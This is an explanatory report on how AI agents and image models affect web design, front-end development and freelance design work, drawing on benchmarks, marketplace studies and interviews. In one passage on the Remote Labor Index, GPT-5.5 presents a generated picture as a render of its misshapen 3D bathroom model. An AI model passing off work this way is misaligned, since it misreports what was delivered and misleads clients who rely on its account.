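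Nine models scored an average of 92 for colour palette, 83 for layout and 82 for components such as menus and cards. They averaged 76 for typography, 59 for overall visual character and 44 for interaction, including effects triggered when the pointer passes over a picture. They also scored higher for copying a feature (82) than for adapting it to a new purpose (75). Current models can therefore take over much of the routine styling, but a designer still has to judge whether the parts make a coherent page. Ten web-development experts who reviewed 100 of the pages broadly agreed with the automatic scores, though less closely on visual style.

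### Small visual errors

An agent that checks its own screenshot can correct only the mistakes it notices. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the mugs without steam in a picture. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of all wrong answers. The models most often misjudged a position, direction or path (31% of wrong answers) or miscounted objects (23%).

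Many of the answers were off by one or had a single wrong element. Similar errors on a web page might be a missing icon or a label beside the wrong field, but this is an inference, since the questions weren't about web pages.

More reasoning time helped much less with pictures than with text. Kelly and colleagues grouped the questions into sets of four similar ones and estimated how often a model would get a whole set right on four tries at each question. When they reduced the reasoning effort of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon from high to low, this rate fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on mathematical and rule-following questions, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on visual questions. Giving an agent more time to reason about a screenshot of its page may therefore not help it notice a misplaced label.

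The models' visual perception is improving quickly, though. On the same strict measure for visual questions, GPT-6 Astra scored 73.9% and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 90.2%. *RefCraft* includes only the older model, so its best score is probably out of date. Individual human testers answered 90.8% of the original questions correctly, which is lower than the best models' single-try scores on the full set.

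All the models still fail on some of the same harder images. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 items, and for 62% of the counting items, none of the first eight models tested gave a correct answer in any of three attempts. Even after GPT-6 Astra was added, the best score for recognising text in images was only 45.3%. Using a second model to check the first doesn't help much if both tend to miss the same things.

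### Accessibility and code that a team can maintain

Some defects don't appear in a screenshot. An accessible page works for people who use a keyboard instead of a mouse, and for people who use a screen reader, which reads the page aloud. If a button shows only a picture of a bin and the code gives it no name, a blind user may hear only "button".

*Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites* (2026) reports on 90 websites that coding agents built from descriptions. Automatic checkers gave them an average accessibility score of 88.33 but found about 80 violations per site. On average, each site broke fewer than four different rules, so each broken rule accounted for more than 20 violations. The same faulty component probably appeared many times, so a developer who knew the rule could fix many violations at once. Charts were a particular weakness. Of the 30 versions of a travel planner with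 an interactive pie chart of expenses, 25 had defects in their charts or other graphics. Websites built by people also have many accessibility errors, so these counts alone don't show that the agents are worse.

A professional page also has to fit into code that other people will change later. Most teams use a framework such as React, Vue or Angular, which supplies a common structure and reusable components. *DesignBench* (2025) tests how well models create, edit and repair pages in all three. A correct change can still be unwelcome if it duplicates existing code or ignores the team's conventions.

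METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI, asked maintainers of open-source software to review code changes written by AI agents. All the changes had passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected roughly half. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human developers, had no chance to respond to comments, so METR doesn't treat the result as a fundamental limit on what agents can do.

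The coding company Cognition has since turned this kind of review into a benchmark. Its *Introducing FrontierCode* lists correctness, test quality, style and keeping the change within scope among the criteria. For *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), more than 20 open-source developers wrote tasks based on projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each task. A solution that fails any blocking criterion gets zero, and the rest get a weighted score.

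At the launch in October 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, GPT-6 Astra 42.8% and Kimi K3 17.7%. In November, Anthropic reported 49.1% for its newer Claude Fable 5.2. The share of changes that a maintainer would accept is probably higher than these scores, since acceptable solutions can still lose marks for minor faults.

Some of the criteria concern what Cognition calls thoroughness, such as whether an agent asked to fix a bug in one place also fixes it elsewhere. For example, an agent might correct the price format on a product page, as instructed, but leave the same mistake in the basket for customers to find. The tasks cover software in general, so the scores are only an indirect measure of how well the models handle front-end work. Cognition also sells a coding agent, Devin.

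### The handoff from designer to developer

In many companies, an interface designer draws the page, adds notes on spacing and behaviour, and passes the file to a front-end developer. The developer builds it and finds cases that the drawing doesn't cover, such as a customer whose name takes up three lines. The designer checks the result, asks for corrections and waits until the developer has time to make them. Small faults often stay on the page because other work comes first.

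In *The Bull And Bear Case For Digital Design*, Budd (2026), a design founder who became a startup investor, writes that product managers frame the problem and engineers decide what the company can afford to build. A designer who sees that an upgrade page confuses customers has to argue for a place in the schedule to get it fixed.

Several kinds of tool now let one person do more of this sequence. In 2025 Figma introduced Figma Make, which turns a written request or an existing design into a working prototype. It also began to let coding agents read design files. With Vercel's v0 or Lovable, a user can describe a page, get running code and publish it. Google's Stitch generates interface designs from a description, which helps people who can't draw one, such as a developer or a manager. Coding agents such as Claude Code work inside a company's existing code, so a designer with permission to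 change that code can correct the spacing on a live page instead of sending a request to a developer.

A prototype from one of these tools can save work even if nobody publishes it. If a manager brings a clickable page to a meeting, the designer and developer can see what the manager wants before they spend a week on it. The prototype can also add work if the manager has already promised it to a customer and expects the team to make it reliable.

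### Will the specialist role disappear?

One argument about these tools predicts that broader roles will absorb the front-end specialist:

1. Front-end developers spend much of their time turning finished designs into code and assembling standard components.
2. AI does enough of this work that a designer, a general software developer or a product manager can direct it without specialist training.
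3. Those people can also do the rest of the specialist's work, or the company can manage without it.
4. Companies save time when one person takes a feature from idea to finished page.
5. Companies will therefore hire fewer front-end specialists.

The case for AI taking over the coding is strongest for simple sites. North (2026), in *AI Was Coming for Your Design Job*, a column for a web-design trade site, warns that anyone whose selling point is a five-page website has a problem, because AI can increasingly build one before they finish the proposal. Data analysts, who were among the people whose requests became the *JoyFrontBench* briefs, might now build such sites themselves. The *UI2App* results suggest that administration panels and other complicated applications will be harder to hand over to AI.

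The weakest premise is that other people can do the rest of the specialist's work. If a finance dashboard turns a negative transfer into a positive one, a product manager who tests it only with sensible amounts won't notice. A general software developer is more likely to find the fault, so work on large applications will probably pass to general developers before it passes to designers or managers. But a company may not need maintainable code at all for a campaign page that it takes down after a month.

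Even if the argument is right, the number of people who lose their jobs could be much smaller than the number of front-end positions that disappear. A developer who becomes a "product engineer" and takes over some design work is no longer a front-end specialist but still has a job. Front-end job postings have fallen recently, which could reflect this kind of change or companies hiring fewer people.

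### Will cheaper pages create more work?

The opposing argument is that lower costs will raise demand for both designers and front-end developers:

1. AI reduces the cost of designing and building a page.
2. Companies respond with enough additional products, pages and experiments to outweigh the hours saved on each.
3. Professionals make a large share of the additions, instead of managers and customers who use the tools themselves.
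4. The additional work requires both design and front-end skills.

The unfixed faults that Budd describes are some evidence of unmet demand. Companies know about them but leave them because engineering time is scarce, so cheaper engineering should lead to more repairs, although the backlog could run out. Budd also writes that "Nobody needs more screens", which weakens any forecast that depends on companies wanting many more pages.

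North is more optimistic and cites figures from *The Guardian* showing that British design employment grew by 15% between 2020 and 2025, to 2.27 million jobs. That is more than eight times the number of graphic designers in the United States, so the total must include many other kinds of design. Web designers could have lost work while the total grew, and much of the period came before the current tools. The employers in the World Economic Forum's survey expected UI and UX design to be among the fastest-growing jobs, which is more relevant support for part of North's argument. However, growth in interface design doesn't imply growth in front-end development and could even come at its expense.

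An invented example shows how both arguments could be right. A page takes 10 hours to design, 20 to code and 10 to test and repair. AI cuts the coding to 5 hours, so the total falls from 40 hours to 25. If labour is the only cost, buyers get the whole saving, and the elasticity of demand is 1.5, then sales rise from 100 pages to 202.

| Work | Hours before | Hours after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
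| Design | 1,000 | about 2,020 | +102% |
| Coding | 2,000 | about 1,010 | −49% |
| Testing and repair | 1,000 | about 2,020 | +102% |
| Total | 4,000 | about 5,060 | +26% |

Total employment grows by a quarter, and designers have twice as much work. If front-end developers do the testing and repair as well as the coding, their hours rise slightly, from 3,000 to about 3,040. If designers or general software developers take over the testing and repair, front-end developers keep only the coding, about 1,010 hours, and lose two-thirds of their work. Coding hours alone would recover only if demand were far more responsive, with an elasticity of about 2.9.

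The result therefore depends heavily on who checks the pages and how long they have. Better perception could let agents find more of their own mistakes, which would also reduce testing hours. For now, agents can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next, so someone who knows what a working page should do still has to do much of the checking.

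## Whole freelance projects given to AI agents

The Remote Labor Index tests AI agents on complete freelance projects, including work beyond web pages, such as a set of advertisements or an animated film. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, published it in October 2025. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects for which its work is good enough for a client to accept. The highest automation rate was 2.5% at publication and 21% about a year later.

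### The projects and the judges

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited 358 experienced freelancers from the marketplace Upwork for *Remote Labor Index* and paid them an average of $41 for each sample of past work. After filtering these samples and adding some work from elsewhere, they had 240 projects. Each consists of the brief, any files the client supplied and the professional's finished version. The projects cover 23 of Upwork's 64 categories, including graphic design, illustration, logos, video, 3D modelling, architecture and web development.

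The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few large ones, costing up to $22,500, raise the averages to 28.9 hours and $633. The index leaves out work that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and work that nobody can judge right away, such as improving a site's search ranking. It also leaves out most commercial writing, partly because AI could already do many of those projects. The agents had to work from the brief and files alone and were told not to ask questions.

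Mazeika and colleagues considered scoring each project against a checklist, but found that a design could meet every item and still fall short of professional standards. Results from a more recent benchmark, Design Creativity Bench, illustrate the problem. According to Pipeline Mag's AI-generated summary, *AI Models Beat Humans on the Design Brief* (2026), all 15 models met over 90% of the criteria in their briefs, but their interface designs resembled one another more than they resembled human designs.

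For the index, trained evaluators therefore read the brief, open both versions and judge the work as a whole. The AI's version passes if it satisfies the brief at least as well as the freelancer's and a reasonable client would accept it. It can still pass with a small flaw if the freelancer's version has one too. Three evaluators judge each project, and the majority decides. They agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, but it is easy to agree when nearly every project fails. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as the agents' work becomes more complex.

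### Automation rates since 2025

Manus, a general-purpose agent, completed six of the 240 projects in the first round, more than any other agent. Freelancers had valued those six at $1,720, or 1.2% of the $143,991 total, so they were cheaper than average. Later results come from Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* and the current rankings on the Scale Labs site.

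| Agent or model | Results from | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | first half of 2026 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | autumn 2026 | 17.9% |
| GPT-6 Astra | autumn 2026 | 20.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | autumn 2026 | 21.3% |

Opus 5.5's score corresponds to 51 of the 240 projects, one more than GPT-6 Astra's. With that many projects, chance could move such a score by about five percentage points either way, so the order of the top models means little. The rise since 2025 is much too large to be due to chance.

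Better models explain only part of the improvement. In the first round, an attempt cost $2.34 on average. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours per project, more than 30 professional programs and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent also reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The Center for AI Safety found this review especially useful because agents rarely look critically at their own work.

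The published rates combine all categories, so 21% isn't the success rate for graphic design. In the first round, the successes included advertisements, logos, audio editing, written reports and interactive charts. The success rate is probably well above average for simple advertisements and well below average for 3D animation.

A client's savings depend on the cost of each attempt as well as the agent's success rate. Suppose a client gives every $200 project to an agent first and hires a freelancer when the agent fails. At a success rate of 21.25%, the client saves an average of $42.50 per project in freelancers' fees. If each attempt costs $10, the net saving is $32.50, before counting the time spent inspecting the results. If each attempt costs $50, hiring the freelancer every time would be cheaper. But a client who knows what agents do well can give them only those projects. The lost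 work is therefore likely to be concentrated in a few kinds of project, and designers who specialise in them could lose far more than a fifth of their income.

### Halloween advertisements and a pair of earbuds

One project was to make two playful Halloween advertisements for Facebook. They had to include the client's recipe pictures, the name of the sale, the 20% discount and a coupon code. Manus made them with an image generator, and the evaluators accepted the result. The project suited an agent well because the client had supplied the words and pictures, and anyone can quickly check a coupon code.

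Another project, marketing material for a pair of earbuds, required much more work. The client supplied pictures and wanted 3D models of the earbuds and their case, plus five short animations of features such as the silicone tips and the replaceable battery. A 3D artist would normally build the models once and film them from different angles, so the earbuds would look the same in every clip. According to The Washington Post (2026), no agent produced acceptable work. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet built poor 3D models. Manus built none, and its earbuds changed appearance from clip to clip.

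Mazeika and colleagues classified the faults that evaluators reported in about 400 evaluations from the first round.

| Fault | Share of the agents' work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Low quality | 45.6% | Childlike drawings made of basic shapes |
| Missing parts | 35.7% | A video lasting 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes |
| Broken files | 17.6% | An empty file, or a format the client can't use |
| Inconsistency | 14.8% | A house that looks different in each view |

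The shares add up to more than 100% because some work had several faults. Manus's earbuds, for example, were both incomplete and inconsistent.

By July 2026, some of the faults were harder to see. In a jewellery project, Fable 5 designed a much better ring than earlier models had, but the prongs holding the stone were too crude for professional work. In a tree-care company's advertisement, newer models made smoother animation and matched it more closely to the voiceover, but even Fable 5's version wasn't good enough for a client to accept.

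In a bathroom redesign, GPT-5.5 submitted an attractive picture from an image generator as if it were a view of its 3D model. The 3D model was misshapen and had no surface textures. A client who looked only at the picture could have approved the project without knowing that the 3D model didn't match it.

### What image models can now do

Mazeika and colleagues trained their evaluators to watch for common faults in AI-generated work, including unreadable text, objects that change between files, and non-vector images where the client had asked for vector artwork. Image models have since improved in all these areas. Early generators often drew shapes that only looked like letters, but current models from OpenAI and Google can usually produce a legible headline. A user can change a shirt or the sky and keep most of the rest of the picture. Given reference pictures, a model can also draw the same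 character in a new pose, which a children's book needs on every page. Small differences can still appear over a long series, so someone has to compare the pictures.

Files that a designer can edit are harder to produce. A designer's working file usually keeps the text, product and background on separate layers, so a client can change the price without remaking the advertisement. Most image generators return a single flat picture, although some newer models, such as Alibaba's Qwen-Image-Layered, can split one into layers. Logos need vector files, which describe curves and shapes instead of coloured dots and so stay sharp at any size. Adobe Illustrator and Recraft can generate these from a description.

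Language models can also write the code for a vector image directly. In *Claude Fable 5.2 for Designers* (2026), Zieminski, a product builder, describes giving the model seven design briefs on its launch day. It did best on posters, logos, icons and charts, which it could lay out on a grid, but it couldn't make photographs or brushwork. It placed the shapes without seeing the result, and most of the faults disappeared after Zieminski sent back a screenshot. It could review an animation only as a series of still frames. This was one person's informal trial, so it is better evidence of the kinds of file the model can make than of how they compare with a designer's.

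### Why single images came first

Someone generating single images can throw most of them away. If only 30% are usable, ten attempts give a 97% chance of at least one good picture, and the person can usually see which one it is. An agent working alone on a whole project has to get every part right, so small failure rates compound, as they did in *JoyFrontBench*. The earbuds project needed five clips and two models. If an agent had an independent 90% chance of getting each one right, it would complete the project 48% of the time. But the parts depend on one another, so a mistake in the earbud model would spoil every clip that uses it.

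In a separate test of office work, Claude Fable 5 met more of the individual criteria than any other model, but it met all of them on only 3% of tasks, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*.

Agents also struggle to check work in professional file formats. To find the fault in GPT-5.5's bathroom, a reviewer has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for this kind of checking and adjusted it to match human verdicts on older AI models. When the judge graded newer work, it put GPT-5.5's automation rate at 17.9%, almost three times the rate human reviewers found. A company that relied on such a judge would accept a lot of work that a paying client would reject.

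### Are the projects harder than ordinary freelance work?

If the projects were unusually hard, the index would understate how much ordinary freelance work agents can do. Mazeika and colleagues found a similar average completion time in a sample of 275 completed Upwork jobs. But length is a poor guide to difficulty for AI. The Center for AI Safety found that success rates didn't fall as projects took people longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they fail at some jobs that a professional does quickly, such as transcribing music.

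The mix of projects is a better reason to think the rates are too low. The index contains a lot of video, 3D and architectural work and excludes the writing that AI could already do, whereas Upwork has a larger share of software jobs, which agents handle relatively well. Freelancers may also have chosen their better work to sell as samples, which would raise the standard the agents had to match. Some buyers, like the café owner who settles for a cheap menu drawing, would accept weaker work than the evaluators did.

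The projects are also easier than ordinary work because every brief is complete and no client changes it halfway through. The index doesn't test, for example, whether an agent can help a client who dislikes a logo but can't explain why. Brand and Burnham argue in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks in such benchmarks are so self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could do a whole profession.

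Outsiders can't easily judge the net effect of these biases because Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of the 240 projects private so they don't end up in training data. Epoch AI, a research group that reviews benchmarks, labels the index "Not enough info" on its *Remote Labor Index* page.

### A designer who uses AI

Scale AI chose freelance projects because they show what agents can do on their own. But freelancers also compete with other freelancers who use AI, and with clients who use it themselves. Suppose a set of brand materials takes a designer 10 hours, and an agent makes everything except a usable vector logo, which a designer then fixes in one hour. The index counts the project as a failure, even though it now needs nine fewer hours of paid work.

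Epoch AI tested models on its own work, which gives a better idea of how much an agent leaves for a person to do. Six models each had one attempt, without human help, at 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The two leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met an average of 65% of the criteria for employees' work (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). The time saved may be less than 65%, because the remaining faults may be the hardest to fix, and someone has to find them first. In one task, Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still produced a cluttered chart, while a staff designer made a clean, simple one.

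Hong and colleagues had already removed basic chart-making from the test, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates that step. In a November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) found that even these newer models fell short of the standard for employees.

Freelancers who use AI can still lose work if clients stop commissioning it. Huxiu's *扒了自由职业平台的数据，我发现普通人赚外快越来越难了* (2026) reports that 76% of freelancers on the marketplace Fiverr use AI tools, and that AI has hit Upwork contracts of $500 or less especially hard. More than half of the projects in the index are in that price range. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with Upwork, finds that AI-related projects have larger budgets and involve more hours.

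## Freelance marketplaces after the arrival of image generators

Freelance marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr should show a fall in demand for designers before company payrolls do, because clients buy one logo or one web page at a time and can stop without laying anyone off. The marketplaces publish job posts with the date, budget and required skills, so researchers can count them week by week.

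Freelance work is irregular even in good times. Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, found that the average freelancer on Upwork started a job once every two or three months and earned around $200 a month on the site. Upwork was probably a side income for many of these freelancers, so their experience may differ from that of designers who live on freelance work.

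Three studies cover the first year or so after image generators reached the public in 2022. One found a 17% fall in job posts for image work, one found that each freelancer got about 2% fewer jobs, and one found no clear change. All three use difference-in-differences, comparing image work with work that the generators were less likely to affect, but the researchers counted differently, which explains much of the conflict in their results. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026), a study of online freelancing in Kenya, cites this conflict as an example of how hard it is to measure AI's effect on freelancers in detail.

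### Three studies of the first year

Hui and colleagues collected the work histories of about 81,000 Upwork freelancers in April 2023. They compared freelancers who offered design, image editing or art with those in other occupations, excluding writers because ChatGPT affected them. After OpenAI introduced the image generator DALL-E 2 in April 2022, the design and art freelancers' monthly jobs fell by 2.1% and their monthly earnings by 5.2%, relative to the comparison group. For a freelancer earning the sample's average of $230 a month, the drop in earnings is about $12 a month.

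In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024) analysed 1.2 million fixed-price job posts from July 2021 to July 2023 on a large, unnamed marketplace, sorting them by the skills clients asked for. They compared graphic design and 3D modelling with data entry, audio and video work, which they considered less exposed to AI. In the year after 20 July 2022, posts for image work fell by 17% relative to the comparison group, with falls of 18.5% for graphic design and 15.6% for 3D modelling. A separate comparison, covering the eight months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, found a 21% fall for writing and coding jobs, including a 20.6% fall for software, app and web development.

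Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, used 1.6 million job posts from September 2021 to August 2023, which they grouped by required skills into more than a thousand small markets. They report that posts fell by 22.1% after ChatGPT's release in markets whose skills were close to what language models do, relative to the other markets. They read that figure directly off a logarithmic scale. Converted to an ordinary percentage, the fall is about 20%, close to the result of Demirci and colleagues.

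The two studies have different results for image work. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues compared image-related markets with the same control group. Posts changed by −0.2% between July and November 2022 and by about −5% after ChatGPT's release, and neither figure was statistically distinguishable from zero. The margins of error run from roughly −8% to +8% for the first figure and from −11% to +1% for the second, so a moderate fall is possible, but a 17% fall is unlikely. Liu and colleagues suggest that image generators weren't yet powerful or general enough to affect many freelance jobs.

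| Study | Image work studied | Comparison group | Outcome | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hui and colleagues | Design, image editing, art | Other freelancers, except writers | Jobs per freelancer | −2.1% |
| Hui and colleagues | Design, image editing, art | Other freelancers, except writers | Earnings per freelancer | −5.2% |
| Demirci and colleagues | Graphic design, 3D modelling | Data entry, audio, video | Job posts | −17% |
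| Liu and colleagues | Jobs with image-related skills | Jobs with little exposure to language models | Job posts, July to November 2022 | −0.2%, not significant |
| Liu and colleagues | Jobs with image-related skills | Jobs with little exposure to language models | Job posts, after ChatGPT | −5%, not significant |

### Why the results differ

Timing doesn't explain the gap. When Demirci and colleagues used only the months before ChatGPT's release, they still found a fall of about 13%, while Liu and colleagues found almost none over nearly the same months. Hui and colleagues started counting in April 2022, about three months before the first public release in Demirci and colleagues' timeline. Including those early months would dilute their estimate, but not by enough to explain the difference between 17% and 2%.

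The choice of marketplace probably doesn't explain it either, at least for the two studies of job posts, because both may well have used data from the same site. Liu and colleagues don't name their marketplace, but clients there used 2,719 different skill tags, and clients in Demirci and colleagues' data used 2,712 over almost the same two years.

The job categories may matter more. Liu and colleagues grouped together all jobs that listed an image-related skill, so their image markets may include mixed jobs, such as a website that also needs a logo. Clients who began generating logos themselves would still have posted many of those jobs. Demirci and colleagues' categories raise a different doubt, because posts for 3D modelling fell almost as much as those for graphic design, although the generators of 2022 made flat pictures. Some clients may have replaced 3D product renderings with generated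 pictures, but the estimate also depends on the statistical method. One of the paper's four methods puts the fall in 3D modelling at about 3%, which is indistinguishable from zero.

The choice of comparison group has a large effect on the result. Demirci and colleagues publish the average logarithm of weekly posts for each category, before and after the generators arrived. Readers can use those averages to work out what the study would have found for graphic design with only one comparison category.

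| Comparison category | Relative change in graphic design posts |
|---|---|
| Data entry | −10% |
| Video | −20% |
| Audio | −25% |
| All three | −19% |

Posts fell in all these categories, but least in audio and video. If demand for video was growing for reasons unrelated to AI, the method wrongly counts graphic design's lack of similar growth as an effect of image generators.

The weighting matters even more, because Demirci and colleagues used weekly counts for 61 countries and gave a country with a handful of posts as much weight as one with hundreds. They also list each category's share of posts, which allows a comparison of totals. Image work rose from 27.6% of posts before the generators to 30.2% afterwards, while the comparison group rose from 12.2% to 13.5%. Total image posts therefore fell by only about 1% relative to the comparison group. The same calculation around ChatGPT's release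 gives a fall of 29% for writing and 13% for software, app and web development, so those results hold up much better.

Small counts can also distort the comparison. Researchers often add one to every count before taking logarithms, because zero has no logarithm. If posts fell by 30% in every category, a category that had 20 posts a week would then appear to fall by 29%, and a category that had one post would appear to fall by only 15%. Graphic design was by far the largest of the five categories in this comparison, so this alone could make it look worse than the others. When Demirci and colleagues used a method designed for counts, the fall in image work was 12% instead of 17%.

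Hui and colleagues' figure for jobs probably understates the fall. In a typical month, only 24% of the freelancers in their sample had any work. Suppose 240 out of 1,000 freelancers have one job each, and 14 of them lose it. The number of jobs falls by 5.8%, but Hui and colleagues' formula for handling months without work gives a fall of only 1.2%. In their data, the share of image freelancers who got any work fell by 1.4 percentage points, about 6% of the 24% who normally did. The proportional fall in jobs was therefore probably closer to 6% than to 2%. The earnings figure depends on the same formula and is also approximate.

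Counting jobs per freelancer can hide further losses. If 100 freelancers share 100 jobs, and then 17 jobs disappear and 15 freelancers quit, those who stay have on average only about 2% fewer jobs. Hui and colleagues could collect only the profiles that were still active in April 2023, so freelancers who had closed their accounts are missing from their data.

With these adjustments, the studies' results are much closer to each other. The first image generators probably reduced freelance image work by between zero and about 10%. ChatGPT's early effect on writing and coding was larger, and both studies of job posts found it.

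### Who lost work within a category

Hui and colleagues also tested whether being good at the job protected freelancers. They used six measures: number of past jobs, past earnings, the skill level of past jobs, a "Top Rated" badge, hourly rate and success rate. None of the six significantly reduced the losses of image freelancers. On three (past earnings, skill level and success rate), stronger freelancers lost significantly more. A freelancer who had earned twice as much as another before the generators arrived lost roughly a further 0.8% of jobs and 2.3% of income. In their text, Hui and colleagues attribute effects of about this size to a 1% difference in past earnings, but the scale in their table doesn't support that.

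This result may arise partly because freelancers who had no work couldn't lose any. Hui and colleagues suggest other explanations. Weaker freelancers may have used AI more and closed some of the gap, or top freelancers may have suffered because they kept their prices high when a cheap substitute appeared. The data don't include job posts or records of who used AI, so Hui and colleagues can't tell which explanation is right.

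Other evidence suggests that small jobs and beginners were the most exposed. *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), by Ole Teutloff and colleagues, examines demand for different skills on a freelance marketplace. A review by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, including Teutloff, reports that demand for writing, translation and similar skills that AI could replace fell by 20 to 50%. The 2025 study found that demand fell most sharply for short-term jobs, and that demand for novices also fell in fields where AI mainly assists people.

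Teutloff and colleagues found the largest falls in demand in text work, but a simple logo resembles a short translation, because the brief fits in a sentence and the client can usually judge the result at once. Stephany (2026) argues in *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* that standardisation is the main risk factor for freelancers. Liu and colleagues' results fit that view. In markets exposed to language models, job posts fell by about 26% where budgets were low and 17% where they were high.

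Image generators can hurt freelancers at the top and the bottom of the market at the same time. An established illustrator can lose some existing work while a beginner never gets a first job. A study that tracks changes in each person's earnings misses the beginner's loss, because the beginner earned nothing before the generators arrived and still earns nothing.

Freelance web developers faced more competition for each job as well as falling demand. Liu and colleagues looked separately at jobs that mainly use scripting languages, such as JavaScript. Posts fell by 17% relative to the comparison group, but the total number of bids didn't fall significantly, so the average job attracted about 24% more bids. ChatGPT had made it easier for freelancers from other fields to write code. Those with top ratings or higher past earnings moved into programming the most.

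Shifting towards programming may have protected some freelancers' earnings. Among freelancers who had earned money on the site before ChatGPT, those in exposed work who didn't shift lost about a fifth of their earnings relative to freelancers in less exposed work, while those who did shift had no significant loss. However, the freelancers who shifted may have been more capable or determined to begin with, so this doesn't show that learning to code would have protected the others.

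### From 2023 to 2026

All three studies end in 2023, when image generators still often failed to put legible text in a picture. The studies measured the effects of early tools, so their results can't be used to predict the effects of current ones.

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (Chin, Kala and colleagues, 2026), a report by OpenAI and Upwork staff, gives each category's share of Upwork posts in the first half of 2026 and the change from a year earlier.

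| Category | Share, first half of 2025 | Share, first half of 2026 | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graphic, editorial and presentation design | 10.61% | 10.47% | −1% |
| Art and illustration | 1.24% | 1.10% | −11% |
| Web and mobile design | 5.84% | 5.16% | −12% |
| Video and animation | 8.60% | 9.98% | +16% |
| Software testing | 8.12% | 8.70% | +7% |
| Mobile development | 5.54% | 7.81% | +41% |

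Web development's share fell by 1.98 percentage points, more than any other category's. Mobile development gained slightly more than web development lost, so some clients may have asked for an app instead of a website. Software testing also rose, which may be because clients build more with AI and then need someone to find the faults, though the report includes no test of that explanation. Graphic design kept almost all of its share, while illustration and interface design each lost more than a tenth of theirs.

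A category's share of posts doesn't show whether its number of posts rose or fell. If total posts on Upwork dropped by 10%, graphic design would have lost about 11% of its posts despite its stable share. Both companies also have a stake in the subject, since OpenAI sells the AI and Upwork earns fees from hiring.

Art and illustration accounted for 5.91% of the ChatGPT conversations that Chin and colleagues sampled, about five times its share of Upwork posts. Graphic design made up 2.30% of conversations but more than 10% of posts. From early 2023 to late 2025, categories with relatively heavy ChatGPT use tended to lose share on Upwork. The pattern held for 43 of 63 categories, but Chin and colleagues don't treat it as proof that ChatGPT replaced freelancers. Many of the illustration requests may come from people who would never have paid for a picture.

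Spending records show more directly what clients did instead. Ramp, which supplies payment cards and expense software to American businesses, studied its customers' payments from 2021 to 2025 in *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026). The businesses that had relied most on freelance marketplaces before ChatGPT cut that spending and adopted AI faster than the others. For each dollar they cut from marketplace spending, they spent about three cents more on AI.

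The three-cent figure covers payments for writing, coding and office work as well as design, so it isn't the cost of replacing a dollar's worth of design. Some of the other 97 cents may have gone to employees, or to freelancers whom the businesses paid directly. Still, the figure suggests that a client can spend very little on AI to replace a freelancer, and an illustrator can't match such a price by working slightly faster.

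The marketplaces' own accounts are harder to interpret, because a marketplace can report growth while its freelancers, as a group, earn less. Fiverr reported 3.6 million active buyers at the end of 2024, down from 4.1 million a year earlier, while average annual spending per buyer rose from $278 to $302. These figures imply that total spending fell from about $1.14 billion to $1.09 billion. Fiverr's revenue still rose by 8%, because the company earned more from each sale and sold other services.

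Average budgets can also mislead. Demirci and colleagues found that among employers who posted jobs both before and after ChatGPT's release, maximum budgets for writing and coding jobs rose by nearly 6% relative to the comparison group. Clients may have been willing to pay more, but the average also rises if the cheapest jobs disappear. If a client who used to post two $20 jobs and one $200 job drops one of the $20 jobs, the average budget rises from $80 to $110, but freelancers earn $20 less.

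### Using AI while it lowers prices

Platform data rarely show how prices change for the same small task. Hasan (2026), in *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, interviewed 30 Bangladeshi freelancers about this between May and August 2025. Eleven were in design or media, nine built software or websites, and nine did marketing or writing. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, including ten of the eleven in design or media. Sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, 13 of whom used it themselves.

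A graphic designer and video editor said that a logo used to take three to five days, but AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. Another participant said freelancers used to have an unwritten rule against designing a logo for less than five dollars, but people were now doing it for one to three dollars. He blamed the lower prices first on inexperienced freelancers, then on template sites such as Canva, and then on AI. He had moved from graphic design to academic writing.

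Clients can also cite AI to push down a freelancer's price, even if AI does none of the work. One marketer said that when she asked clients why they were offering less, they answered, "I can do this with AI, too." A freelancer who can't afford to turn down the job may have to accept the lower price even if the client is wrong.

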